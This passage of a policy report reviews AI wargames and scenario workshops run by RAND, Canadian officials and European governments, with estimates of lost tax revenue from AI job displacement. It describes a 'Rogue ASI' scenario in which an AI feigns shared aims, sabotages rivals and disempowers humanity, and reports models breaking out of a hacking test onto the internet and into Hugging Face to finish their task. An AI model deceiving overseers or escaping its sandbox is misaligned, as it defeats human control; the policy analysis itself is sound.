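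The players complained that they knew too little about LING MAO and about the progress of similar American systems. They wanted playbooks for protecting infrastructure, coordinating with allies and managing economic disruption. The disruption in this scenario comes from cyberattacks, and a government can hope to repair the damage. Plans for that kind of recovery, such as reopening banks, would be of limited use to people whose jobs AI had permanently replaced.

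LING MAO is also a long way from superintelligence, since it only has to be extremely good with software.

### A virus from an AI model

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten games with 119 participants, who included senior officials, analysts and subject experts. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, causing a global pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to get similar biological weapons.

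Players disagreed about whether AI is a "force multiplier" or a "game changer" for biological threats, which affects what a government should do. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 people in the world know how to create a dangerous virus. If AI only helps them work twice as fast, intelligence agencies can keep watching the same 1,000 people. If it allows a million people to do the same work, no agency can watch them all, and restricting the AI models looks much more attractive.

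Restricting models has drawbacks too, since a model that refuses to discuss how viruses spread is less useful to someone developing a vaccine. Players debated this conflict between security and scientific or commercial progress, and discussed where to set the thresholds for escalation and deterrence.

Participants' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. This would help whether a virus came from a laboratory accident, a terrorist or an animal, so it resembles the "no-regret" responses in Robot Insurgency. If cases doubled every four days, health officials who noticed the outbreak 12 days earlier would face an eighth as many. Participants also wanted closer monitoring of who was acquiring AI-enabled biological weapons.

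### When anger about jobs becomes a security problem

RAND ran a game called Societal Warfare seven times between June 2025 and April 2026, with players who included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes a scenario in which China runs an online influence campaign that exploits Americans' anger about AI taking jobs and their fears about its safety. The campaign then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure.

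The players struggled to work out what was happening in time to respond. A crowd outside a data centre might include local people who have lost their jobs, others who have read false stories from abroad, and one person paid to cut a cable. Police at the gate can't easily tell them apart. State and local officials may have to deal with the crowd first, without clear communication from federal agencies or enough understanding of the systems involved.

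Players also concluded that the false stories worked because people already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because the stories were convincing. If so, removing the stories would not solve most of the problem. RAND therefore recommends treating public trust as a national security priority, partly by supporting retraining, community resilience and credible safety commitments from AI companies. Its other recommendations are mostly about attribution, intelligence, allies and ways to retaliate.

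In Societal Warfare, the crisis starts with a foreign campaign and the players hold security posts. Its call for retraining barely qualifies it as a mixed exercise under this report's definitions. RAND recommends retraining as a way to protect the country from manipulation. An official who took that literally might spend retraining money where hostile propaganda was strongest instead of where most people had lost their jobs.

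RAND paid for these seven games from its own resources, which include operating income, unrestricted gifts and its investment fund.

### Why the same findings keep coming back

Players wanted faster attribution in Robot Insurgency, Cyber Surprise and Societal Warfare. The government's poor visibility into AI companies came up in some form in those three scenarios and in Two Moonshots. Every scenario led to calls for new playbooks.

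Some of this agreement comes from RAND's design. The scripts for Robot Insurgency and Cyber Surprise leave the attacker's identity uncertain, and in Robot Insurgency the facilitator invited players to discuss it, so it is unsurprising that players asked for better attribution. RAND's notetakers also look specifically for missing playbooks, and few groups would finish a two-hour simulated disaster by concluding that the government already had all the plans it needed.

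The specific gaps are more useful because RAND or a government department can check them outside the game. Players needed to know which infrastructure to disconnect first, whether anyone could order a shutdown, and how to communicate if the phone network failed.

The difficulty of seeing inside AI companies also seems to be more than a product of the scripts, since it came up in scenarios about a race, a rogue AI, a Chinese cyber system and a propaganda campaign. Another RAND report, *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025), reached similar conclusions about preparing for AI-enabled cyberattacks. It recommended that the government expand its AI expertise and access, make critical infrastructure more resilient and keep wargaming. The report offers some support, but hardly independent support, because it comes from the same organisation.

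Smith and colleagues leave the question of which policies are best to later analysis of a larger number of games. They made small changes to the script between their four runs. They report that "many" or "some" players held a view without giving numbers, so readers can't tell whether three people in a room supported an idea or nine.

They plan one version of the game in which players can trace the attack quickly, and another in which the country has already invested in protecting its infrastructure. Comparing these with the original could show whether either investment changes what players decide, which the first four games can't do. They also proposed giving players finished playbooks to criticise, which would show more about a plan's quality than asking players to write another one.

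### How many games there have been

By October 2025 RAND had run 52 games using nine scenarios, totalling more than 1,400 player hours, according to Girven, who works on the project. That is about 13 players per two-hour game. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI later put the number of games at "hundreds".

The published reports overlap, so readers can't simply add up their totals:

| Report | Games | Dates, where given |
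|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | Two months from spring 2025 |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | |
| Cyber Surprise | 6 | 2025 |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | |
| Societal Warfare | 7 | June 2025 to April 2026 |
| Synthesis on loss of control | 26 | June 2025 to February 2026 |
| Synthesis on economic and societal effects | 26 | April 2025 to May 2026 |
| Synthesis on Europe | 17 | October 2025 to February 2026 |

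The reports on single scenarios cover 33 games, none of which should appear twice. The three syntheses could overlap, so one game could count towards two or even three totals. RAND drew its loss-of-control synthesis from five scenarios: Cyber Surprise, Business and Civil Society, European Energy, Geopolitics of Energy on the Korean Peninsula, and Remote Control. The economic synthesis also uses Business and Civil Society, and it covers a period that includes all the dates of the loss-of-control games. RAND's European synthesis covers games held in Europe or with European scenarios, so it could well include some of the European Energy games.

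The rows add up to 102 games. Even if none was counted twice, that is well short of "hundreds", so the eight reports leave out a large part of the work.

The number 26 is also an imperfect measure of attention to loss of control. In Cyber Surprise, an AI escaping its operators is only one of three explanations for the attacks, and two of the five scenarios have "energy" in their titles. RAND says players considered what they would need if public support, economic stability and technical control all collapsed, and it describes the aim of its economic synthesis in almost the same words. The loss-of-control synthesis therefore also covers economics, which most of the single-scenario games do not. Its named donors are mostly the same as for Robot Insurgency, except that Tallinn is absent and Coefficient Giving appears in place of Open Philanthropy.

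### A game for members of Congress

On 21 July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research organisation in Washington, ran a comparable tabletop exercise for members of two House of Representatives committees, one on homeland security and the other on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. CSIS's *Red Kraken* links the exercise to an incident that OpenAI disclosed that month. During a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's models had found a way onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, to complete their assigned task.

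Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) describes an exercise in which lawmakers and their staff faced a crisis over Taiwan and China used AI to attack American infrastructure. The exercise was military in both its starting event and the committees involved, which do not write tax law or handle unemployment insurance.

Members of Congress can't order a response to a cyberattack. But if a game shows that no official has the power to shut down an infected power station, they can introduce a bill to create that power, which most of RAND's players can't do. Serving officials can also take what they learn straight back to their offices. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how RAND's European branch used the Day After method with senior policymakers in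 Germany, the Netherlands and France.

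## 2025–2026: workshops for officials in Canada and Europe

Most of the companies that build the most advanced AI are based in the United States, so the players in RAND's American games could summon them. Officials in Canada and Europe have to prepare for the same technology with much less say over who builds it or when.

On 26 March 2025 Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian research organisation. About 30 people came, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry. Instead of playing roles, they discussed written scenarios from a background paper they had received beforehand. Duncan Cass-Beggs, formerly head of strategic foresight at the OECD, and Matthew da Mota described the day in *AI National Security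 Scenarios*, which includes the scenarios and an appendix summarising participants' comments on them, without names.

### Thirty combinations and five futures

Cass-Beggs and da Mota built the scenarios from three variables: how capable AI is by 2030, whether people can reliably control it, and whether many developers, two or only one are at the frontier. The five capability levels are hardly better than today, somewhat better, much better, AGI and superintelligence. They define AGI as matching or exceeding people at most or all relevant mental abilities, and superintelligence as vastly exceeding them. They chose five of the 30 possible combinations.

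Cass-Beggs and da Mota left out AGI because they think superintelligence would follow it almost immediately. Once a company has one system as good as a human expert, it can run many copies day and night. A company with enough chips for 100,000 copies would have the equivalent of 420,000 experts working 40-hour weeks, even if each copy worked no faster than a person.

They may be right, but leaving out AGI also leaves out the years when AI of roughly human ability might do most office work. Two of the five British scenarios for 2030 are set in such years, including the one in which wages collapse but the AI is mostly safe.

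In **AI Stall**, the systems of 2030 are only slightly better than those of 2026, but more reliable, and anyone with a phone can afford them. Firms reorganise around AI as they once did around electricity, only faster. More people need retraining and income support, which the government pays for with revenue from growth. Criminals and terrorists benefit too, because the people defending computer networks and public health have been slow to adopt the new tools.

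In **Precarious Precipice**, AI completes computer tasks that take an expert hours or days, and millions of humanoid robots are working. The most exposed occupations lose huge numbers of jobs. AGI seems one breakthrough away, but experts disagree about whether that breakthrough is coming.

In this future, a country that adopts AI slowly falls behind in wealth and military power, while one that adopts it everywhere creates weak points in vital systems and its people gradually lose influence over decisions. Competition makes it hard to stop in between. A bank that has loan officers check every decision, for instance, may lose its customers to one whose AI approves loans in seconds. Countries are under similar pressure, so Cass-Beggs and da Mota doubt that any of them could hold adoption at a sensible level unless the others accepted the same limit.

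In the **Hypercompetition** scenario, there are two or more superintelligences, all under human control. In one version, two American companies, two Chinese companies and one from elsewhere each own a superintelligence. Governments either leave the companies alone or have fallen under their influence. In the other version, the American and Chinese governments have each merged their country's companies into a national project. Neither government can be confident of defeating the other, which might produce a stable standoff, but a miscalculation in the early years could start a catastrophic war.

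In **Hyperpower**, one company or government builds superintelligence first and uses it to hold back everyone else. It could share the benefits with the world or rule the world permanently. Cass-Beggs and da Mota worry that even an old democracy's checks and balances might fail if one faction controlled both the AI and the army. They suggest that an international body including rival military powers might be safer, because each member could threaten to retaliate if another tried to seize the system.

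Nobody controls the superintelligence in **Rogue ASI** (artificial superintelligence). Careful companies keep their systems contained, but reckless ones overtake them. The winning system pretends to share people's aims while it still needs their help, and sabotages its competitors. Once it has robot factories that can build more robot factories, it destroys or disempowers humanity.

### The authors' doubts

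Cass-Beggs and da Mota think it highly unlikely that people could control a superintelligence, at least if one arrives soon. They included Hypercompetition and Hyperpower because some companies and policymakers are aiming for one that people control, and somebody should work out what would happen if those efforts succeeded.

Their main reason is that a lesser intelligence would have to control a vastly greater one. They discuss a possible solution called scalable oversight, in which people use a trusted AI system to check a slightly stronger one, then use that one to check the next, and so on. But the method fails if any one check fails. If there were ten checks and each had a 95% chance of working, the chance that all of them worked would be only about 60%. They are most pessimistic about a superintelligence that arrives by 2030, because that would leave less time for research that could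 make each check more reliable.

They also call the premise of AI Stall highly unrealistic, and use that future to mark the lower limit of what could happen. Of the five futures, only Precarious Precipice and Rogue ASI have premises that they don't call unrealistic.

In a footnote, they consider a deliberate version of Precarious Precipice, in which governments ban AGI and superintelligence and AI stays just below human level. They think the ban would be hard to maintain, but that the world could be very prosperous and much less dangerous. AI in that world would still be good enough to cause massive job losses, which governments would have to deal with.

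### Where the advice on jobs stops

Cass-Beggs and da Mota list economic effects, dangers and policies for every scenario:

| Scenario | Economy | Main dangers | Advice on jobs and incomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Rapid growth, with some workers displaced | Misuse by criminals, terrorists and hostile states | Retraining, income support, lower living costs |
| Precarious Precipice | Very high growth and massive job losses | Great-power conflict, accidents, gradual loss of human influence | New systems for distributing income, and help for countries that fall behind |
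| Hypercompetition | Exponential growth, and possibly no human work at all | War between superintelligent powers | None |
| Hyperpower | A massive boost to growth, with a wide gap between the AI's controllers and everyone else | Permanent tyranny | None |
| Rogue ASI | Exponential growth that doesn't benefit people | Human extinction | None |

The advice on incomes does not extend to a situation where human work might lose all its economic value. For the two futures with a controllable superintelligence, nearly all the advice is about preventing war and stopping one faction from taking over.

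A reasonable argument for this is that a superintelligence could produce enough to give everyone a high income, but whoever controlled it would decide whether to do so, and a dictator could ignore any basic income law that an earlier parliament had passed. But even if good institutions keep control, the government still has to decide who gets how much, and it needs a way to pay them. It also has to decide whether people in other countries get anything, which would matter a great deal to Canadians if the superintelligence were American.

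Cass-Beggs and da Mota also say little about tax. Their assumption that growth will pay for income support is plausible in AI Stall, where many cheap suppliers compete and local firms keep most of the savings. But in Precarious Precipice, the companies with the best AI may dominate whole industries. They recommend new systems for distributing income in that case, but don't explain where a country that imports its AI would find the money.

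Cass-Beggs and da Mota divide their recommendations into 11 "no regrets" actions, which would help in several or all of the futures, and "necessary bets", which matter most in a particular one. Support for displaced workers is among the 11. Governments normally carry out only the "no regrets" actions and keep the bets in reserve. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think AI may move too fast for that, so governments may have to start on both as soon as possible. They describe the cost as relatively modest.

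I doubt governments could carry out all of the bets at once. One bet for AI Stall is to speed up adoption by removing regulations, while one for Precarious Precipice is an international limit on how much of society countries automate. A government can draft both policies but can't carry them both out.

### What the participants said

The appendix covers seven discussions, because Hypercompetition and Hyperpower each had two versions. If each discussion had its own group, a group would have had about four people, so "some participants" may mean two. Five of the seven discussions were about superintelligence, and everyone had received the authors' background paper. The workshop's main finding, that governments must prepare for superintelligence, is therefore unsurprising.

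Participants talked about unemployment mostly as a threat to public order. Those who discussed AI Stall expected job losses to cause unrest while the same AI tools made lone attackers more dangerous. In the Precarious Precipice discussion, some people expected AI to raise productivity, but others thought employers would simply demand more work and compete harder, which could cost many jobs. Several expected workers to organise around ideas such as a universal basic income. The discussion's recommendations included stronger housing and income support, making it the most focused on economics of the seven discussions.

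In two discussions, participants considered the same technology with different owners. When the United States had the only superintelligence, they debated the benefits at length. Some thought it might solve every problem. Others replied that many problems persist because governments lack the will to act, which a superintelligence wouldn't necessarily change. Participants also saw nuclear war as the first and main risk, since a rival might strike before the gap in power became too wide. A rival that believed the reports could strike even if the superintelligence didn't exist.

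In the scenario where China had superintelligent AI, the participants named no benefits, and some called it the worst thing that could happen. Several saw the United States as Canada's ally and thought shared values would reduce the danger if Western democracies developed it first. When someone asked what would happen if American politics changed, some answered that the pragmatic approach was to hope to be on the Americans' good side. That may describe Canada's position accurately, but it gives officials very little to prepare.

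In the Rogue ASI discussion, participants considered destroying the world's electronics with electromagnetic pulses, and acknowledged that mass starvation would follow. They preferred to prevent this through international agreements, with research on control and emergency planning as further defences. One participant compared the planning to wheelchair ramps, which also help people with prams. Paper archives and isolated networks would similarly be useful in many disasters unrelated to AI.

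The authors' summary lists among the participants' recommendations a much broader proposal that nobody should develop AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable. The nearest equivalents in the appendix are the agreements against an uncontrollable superintelligence and a suggestion to license AI development. The broader proposal may reflect the authors' views more than the participants'.

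At the end of the day's workshop, one participant observed that the riskiest scenarios were those in which the fewest actors controlled superintelligence. Spreading it more widely would make tyranny harder, but it would also mean that more developers could lose control of their systems. If each developer independently had a 10% chance of losing control, the chance that at least one did would rise from 10% with one developer to 41% with five.

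### Canada's other scenarios

The Canadian government also has scenarios with no superintelligence in them. In 2026, its foresight organisation, Policy Horizons Canada, published *Foresight on AI*, which contains four futures illustrated with comics and invented documents from as late as 2035. Policy Horizons staff had led two of the discussion groups in Ottawa.

In one future, AI is everywhere and privacy is mostly gone. A mother gets an alert from the sensors at her son's school that he has just taken his third bathroom break of the day. In another, people let AI agents choose their friends and handle their dates, and some fall in love with the agents. In a third, AI is widespread but unreliable, and almost nobody can find out who is responsible for its mistakes. A woman with good credit can't rent a flat, apparently because her landlord's software counted her brother's visits against her.

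The fourth future is mainly about work. AI and robots push down wages and make jobs harder to find, but they don't fully automate most jobs. Many employees spend their days correcting AI's mistakes, which is tedious and exhausting. One firm lays off staff before its new system is ready and then has to ask them to come back. A woman who is asked back has already used AI to start her own business.

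Policy Horizons Canada also explains why AI might not solve Canada's productivity problems. If a person must check everything an AI system produces, the speed of checking limits the output. For example, an AI system might draft 1,000 decisions on benefit claims a day, but if the office has five officials who can each check 80, it can issue only 400. If the system became reliable enough to work unchecked, the office could issue all 1,000 and dismiss the five officials.

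These futures are hard to use as tests because all four could happen at once. A policy that works with intrusive AI but fails with unreliable AI would probably face both. Policy Horizons offers the futures as a way to question assumptions and gives no specific policy advice. It lists possible effects on employment, privacy, trust and other areas, but does not include falling tax revenue.

The two Canadian sets of scenarios differ on how far AI replaces workers. Policy Horizons describes AI that changes most jobs without replacing them, while most of the Ottawa scenarios involve machines that could replace everyone. Precarious Precipice is the only one of the nine futures with mass unemployment while AI is still short of superintelligence. Security officials were prominent among the people invited to discuss it.

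### FlowGPT

European officials rehearsed a narrower crisis. RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, ran three exercises, in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. The organisers used RAND's Day After method, but the officials played members of a cabinet instead of a security council. Shamir and colleagues reported the results in July 2026.

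The organisers based the scenario on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including Japan, India and Kenya, nominated people to its advisory panel. The review doesn't endorse any particular policy, so the exercises let officials practise making decisions based on its evidence.

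In the first turn, criminals are using an advanced AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded the company that makes it.

Suppose attacks on hospitals have risen from 40 a week to 400. The interior minister wants the company to suspend every anonymous account. The company replies that, according to its own tests, the model adds little to what criminals could already do. Nobody in the government can check this. If the cabinet insists, it will disrupt thousands of honest businesses and admit that it spent public money on a dangerous product. If it waits and the company is wrong, more hospitals will lose their computers.

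The numbers and the minister are invented, but the real players also had to rely on the company's voluntary and possibly biased account of the risk, and they too spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis.

In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable model with few safety limits. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. If suspending FlowGPT accounts had cut the attacks to 100 a week, criminals could now switch to the new model and bring attacks back to 400, while FlowGPT's honest customers would still face the restrictions. The cabinet has no company to pressure, but it can still protect and warn likely targets and work with other governments.

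Shamir and colleagues report that six issues dominated all three sessions, though their list has seven. They also list what the officials wanted to have ready beforehand, and most of the issues have a fairly direct counterpart:

| Issue | Preparation that officials wanted |
|---|---|
| When do attacks become a national crisis? | Thresholds agreed in advance |
| How can a government act against a company it has backed? | Funding and purchasing terms that make the company share information |
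| How can it manage a risk it can't measure? | Its own experts to test AI models |
| How can it limit misuse of open-weight models? | International arrangements that can start quickly |
| How should it protect critical infrastructure? | Regular reviews of which systems are exposed |
| Should it share intelligence only with close allies, or more widely? | None listed |
| How can it use the crisis to make lasting improvements? | None listed |

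The officials also concluded that specific, practical advice for the organisations most at risk was more useful than a general warning or silence.

Some of these answers follow from the script, as in RAND's American games. The organisers gave the government no way to test the model, so the players asked for one. But the wish for purchasing terms is more specific than most findings of this kind, and a finance ministry can act on it by adding a clause to its next contract with an AI company.

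The exercises were about cybersecurity, even with a cabinet present. The crisis starts with cyberattacks by criminals, and none of the officials' priorities concerns jobs, taxes or ownership. The one economic problem raised was the cost of acting against a national champion. The scenario requires only a model that is very good at hacking, not AGI.

RAND analysts also drew on their 17 European games to identify the capabilities and playbooks that players thought Europe would need if AI had harmful effects. Some of those games may have had European scenarios but no European players, so European officials may have played in fewer than 17.

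### What a country without a leading AI company can decide

In the first turn of FlowGPT, the cabinet has more power than many real cabinets do, because the company is domestic and depends on public money. A government whose hospitals and banks use foreign AI starts in a position closer to the second turn.

Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), from RAND, the Centre for Future Generations and several universities, argue in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* that Europe needs a plan for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). RAND's event page for the project, *Is Europe ready for the rise of AGI* (2026), defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful mental work, and puts its possible arrival between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier. Europe has only 5% of the world's computing capacity for AI, and its models are behind the best. On present trends,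 the EU may have to choose between depending heavily on foreign systems and becoming poorer and less influential without them. Negele and colleagues wanted an official report on preparing for AGI, ideally within six months, and a special event to present it to the European Council, where the EU's national leaders meet.

Europe already depends on foreign companies' decisions about access to their AI models. Tech Brew's *GPT for thee, Mythos for me* reported that OpenAI had agreed to let European partners use GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for approved cybersecurity defenders. Most governments still had no access to Anthropic's more powerful Mythos. An official planning Europe's defence against AI-enabled attacks would therefore need to plan for both having and being refused access to such models.

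One proposed solution is for Europe to catch up in AI. *Europe 2031*, a written scenario covering five years, describes a Europe that underestimates AI and ends up politically sidelined, with welfare systems it can no longer pay for. It links foreign ownership of AI to public finances more directly than either Canadian set does. According to The Parliament Magazine's *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive*, critics say it ignores AI safety. Its authors answer that Europe can make AI safer only by competing at the frontier, and propose deregulating the construction of data centres. If they are wrong about safety, Europe would add another competitor to the AI race without making AI safer.

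*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that countries it calls "bridge powers" share the expensive early stage of training a model and then specialise in reliable AI for industries that need to trust it. Partners would gain influence and keep more of their independence, but they would also have to agree on who pays, who gets the computers and who can switch the system off.

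The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, looked for policies that would work in several possible futures. Its paper *AI preparedness* recommends measures including a single European capital market, government salaries for AI experts that are close to industry pay, more computing capacity and AI-powered cyber defence. These would make Europe stronger but do little directly for people who lost their jobs.

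Even if none of this worked, a country like Canada or the Netherlands could do a good deal alone. By my count, five of the 11 "no regrets" actions from the Ottawa workshop need nobody else's permission: spreading reliable AI, investing in skills and computing power, supporting displaced workers, keeping backup archives, and protecting networks and public health. Three involve cooperation with other countries, such as joint safety research. The other three, which cover AI in warfare, incident monitoring, and transparency, are partly domestic but depend heavily on foreign governments or companies.

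Canadian and European governments have much more control over their unemployment systems than over whether anyone builds a superintelligence. They should therefore probably spend more of their preparation on jobs and incomes than Washington does, but their exercises mostly don't. If the profits from AI are abroad, though, these governments will find it harder to raise the money for income support than to secure the legal power to provide it.

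The case for working on the larger danger anyway depends on the stakes. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a 5% chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible not to prepare. If there were a 5% chance of a superintelligence that kills everyone, and Canadian diplomacy had a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing it, that diplomacy would save an average of 2,000 lives in a population of 40 million. That would justify quite a large team of diplomats. The one-in-a-thousand figure is the weakest part of this estimate, since nobody knows whether the true chance is ten times higher or a hundred times lower.

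## 2025–2026: games of an economic crisis

RAND's American games were mostly about attacks, but in two of its scenarios, "Economic Crisis" and "Business and Civil Society", the damage was mainly economic and social. RAND ran 26 games of these scenarios between April 2025 and May 2026. Anton Shenk, Richard Girven, Gregory Smith and Tobias Sytsma combined the results in RAND's synthesis of the economic and societal effects of AGI.

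Both scenarios use the Day After method. In most of RAND's security games, the players advise the president, but in Business and Civil Society they play business and civil society leaders, according to a short description of RAND's report on the discussion website Society Speaks. A chief executive can decide whether to replace her staff with AI, and the head of a charity can decide whom to help, but neither can change taxes or extend unemployment benefits.

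Most of the resulting recommendations concern work, incomes, taxes and the power of AI companies. This makes the series much closer to an economic exercise than Societal Warfare, in which anger about lost jobs matters because China exploits it. But the scenario isn't only about economics, since RAND also used Business and Civil Society games in its synthesis on loss of control.

### Two hours and an AI summary

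With 13 players in a two-hour game, each could speak for about nine minutes, and less once the facilitator had explained the crisis. Players had time to notice that nobody knew how to pay several million new benefit claims, but not to design a tax.

The players came from the United States, Europe and Asia. RAND mentions former government officials, business and civil society leaders, AI policy experts and think tank researchers, but doesn't mention any serving finance officials. Former officials may know well how a treasury works, but they can no longer ask its staff for a revenue estimate. RAND also doesn't say how many players had worked on taxes or unemployment insurance.

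The notetakers used the same template, and RAND checked its AI tool's summary of their notes for accuracy and completeness. Reviewers can easily check a sentence in a summary against the notes, but they have to reread all the notes to find an argument the tool left out. Summaries tend to omit objections that only one player made in one game. RAND could test for such omissions by having two analysts summarise a few of the games without the tool and comparing the results.

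Pooling the two scenarios also makes it unclear which players raised which concerns. RAND reports that players raised a concern "repeatedly" or in "nearly every game", but readers can't tell whether people playing executives were as worried about corporate power as people playing charity directors. Girven describes the games as a growing body of evidence about how people reason when technology moves faster than they can understand it. The disagreements and changes of mind within each game would show that reasoning better than the combined findings do.

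### More people than the safety net can hold

In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers far faster than retraining, unemployment insurance or job programmes could help them.

They were talking about whole categories of jobs, which would make it harder for displaced workers to find new ones. When one accountancy firm closes, its accountants can take their experience to another. If AI can do the work of all accountants, every firm may be cutting staff at once, and that experience loses much of its value. Accountants then have to retrain for a different occupation, which takes longer, and AI may be able to do that work too before they finish.

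Suppose 3 million office workers lose their jobs in a year, and the country's retraining courses can take 400,000 people a year. The last workers would wait more than six years for a place. In most American states, regular unemployment benefits last for up to 26 weeks, so nearly all of the 3 million would run out of benefits before they got a place.

States pay for regular unemployment benefits with payroll taxes on employers, so a permanent fall in employment reduces the system's income while it has more people to support. The pandemic also showed that a sudden rush of claims can badly strain the offices that process them. In 2020 Congress added a flat $600 a week to everyone's benefits, partly because many states' computers couldn't work out a percentage of each person's old wage. But a large share of the people claiming benefits then were waiting to go back to the same employer, which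 people replaced by AI could not do.

The games offer little evidence that displacement on this scale is coming, since AGI and economic disruption were part of the premise. The players argued only that the programmes would fail if job losses came this fast. A labour ministry can check that without believing in AGI, by counting its training places and finding out how many claims its staff can process in a week.

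### What a fall in wages would do to federal revenue

Players also concluded that the American tax system isn't built for an economy in which output grows but employment doesn't. Income tax revenue would shrink just as more people needed public money.

In the financial year that ended in September 2025, the federal government collected about $5.2 trillion, in round figures:

| Source | Revenue | Share of total |
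|---|---|---|
| Individual income tax | $2,660 billion | 51% |
| Payroll taxes | $1,750 billion | 33% |
| Corporate income tax | $450 billion | 9% |
| Customs duties, excise taxes and other | $380 billion | 7% |

Individual income tax also covers dividends, capital gains and the profits of many small businesses. It is reasonable to assume that wages produce two-thirds of its revenue, or about $1,770 billion, and nearly all payroll tax revenue.

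American wages and salaries total roughly $13 trillion a year. If they fell by a tenth, or $1.3 trillion, and the taxes on them fell in proportion, the government would lose about $177 billion in income tax and $175 billion in payroll taxes. Together that is about $350 billion, or 7% of federal revenue.

The loss would depend on whose wages fell. Highly paid people pay a larger share of their wages in income tax, so replacing lawyers and programmers would reduce income tax revenue by more than this. It would reduce payroll tax revenue by less, because the Social Security part applies only to the first $184,500 of a person's earnings in 2026.

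If company profits rose by the same $1.3 trillion, taxing the whole increase at the 21% federal corporate rate would raise about $270 billion. Companies usually pay less because they can deduct investment and book some profits abroad. At an effective rate of 13%, the extra revenue would be about $170 billion.

Shareholders pay tax too. After paying the full 21%, companies would have about $1 trillion left. If a quarter of that were paid as dividends to people who owe 20% tax on them, the tax would raise another $50 billion. Pension funds and foreign investors would pay much less on their dividends, and often nothing.

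| What happens to profits | Lost from wages | Gained from profits | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rise | $350 billion | None | −$350 billion |
| Rise by $1.3 trillion, companies pay 13% | $350 billion | $170 billion | −$180 billion |
| Rise by $1.3 trillion, companies pay 21% | $350 billion | $270 billion | −$80 billion |
| The same, plus tax on dividends | $350 billion | $320 billion | −$30 billion |

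The players were right that revenue would fall, but if the profits stay in the United States and companies pay the full rate, taxes on those profits would replace most of the loss. These cases assume no economic growth, since profits rise by exactly as much as wages fall, whereas the players imagined rising productivity. If profits were taxed at 21%, and ignoring taxes on dividends, federal revenue would break even once profits rose by about $1.29 for every dollar lost in wages; at 13%, they would have to rise by about $2.08.

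This helps explain the more hopeful view in another RAND publication, *The Future of AI Policy Is the Future of Competing Demands*, which describes potential gains from AI for both productivity growth and the federal debt. The two views are compatible if profits grow much faster than wages fall and the government manages to tax those profits.

Some of the gains may be hard to tax. AI companies might compete so fiercely that the savings go to customers as lower prices and profits barely rise. Or investors might receive their gains as higher share prices. *How AI Might Impact the Economy*, an article from Harvard's Graduate School of Arts and Sciences, cites a New York Times analysis that valued the American stock market at more than $75 trillion, roughly two and a half times the country's annual output. AI-related shares accounted for about half of the year's rise in the S&P 500, an index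 of large American companies. An investor whose shares gain $1 million owes no federal income tax on the gain until she sells them, and if she keeps them until she dies, her heirs can usually avoid tax on that gain altogether.

Even if total revenue held up, Social Security pensions and Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people, would lose funding. Payroll taxes mostly pay for these two programmes, while corporate tax goes into the general budget. Half of the $350 billion loss would therefore fall mainly on them, and Congress would have to pass a law to replace that money with the new corporate revenue.

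Public spending would also rise. If wages fell by a tenth because 16 million people lost their jobs, paying each of them $450 a week in benefits for 26 weeks would cost about $190 billion. This half-year of benefits would cost more than the whole shortfall in any of the cases where profits rise.

A fuller analysis has to consider several changes at once, such as faster growth, greater inequality and job losses. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) assess the federal debt and possible policy responses under different combinations of these changes. They consider AI likely to change the economy in major ways, but highly uncertain in how, when and how much. Unlike a two-hour game, their approach could show a finance ministry under which combinations its current taxes would remain adequate.

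### Companies as powerful as governments

Players repeatedly worried that a few companies controlling the most powerful AI could resist oversight, gain control of the political process and concentrate wealth until democratic government became unstable.

By contrast, players of Intelligence Rising, the earlier game about an AI race, often objected to such an outcome. RAND's players may have found the idea easier to accept because their games were about economic disruption from the start, or because the groups included civil society leaders. They also played later, when the leading AI companies were richer. The two series differ in too many ways to show which explanation is right.

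The tax calculation suggests one way a company could gain this power. Payroll and income taxes come from well over 100 million workers, none of whom pays enough to influence the government by threatening to leave. If half of the extra $1.3 trillion in profits went to five AI companies, they would pay about $137 billion a year in tax on it at a 21% rate. Any one of them could threaten to move part of its business abroad while Congress was debating a safety law. Shifting taxes from wages to profits would then protect the budget but make the government more dependent on the companies it was trying to regulate.

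A government still has courts, competition law and the power to license or seize a business. The companies are also rivals, so if one of five refused to cooperate, officials could buy from the other four. The players' fear is therefore much more convincing if one or two companies are far ahead than if many sell nearly the same product.

RAND recommends that the government learn to evaluate frontier AI systems itself instead of relying on what the companies report. European officials asked for their own testing experts after a cybersecurity exercise, so the need for this expertise isn't limited to economic crises. RAND also recommends playbooks for dealing with dominant companies, with measures ranging from sharing information to emergency intervention.

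Emergency intervention is difficult mainly because the people who know how to run the systems work for the company. If the government took over a company and its 500 most important engineers resigned the next day, the government would own a system it couldn't maintain. A useful playbook would have to cover how to keep those people and what the government could do short of a takeover.

### Keeping up with China while keeping order at home

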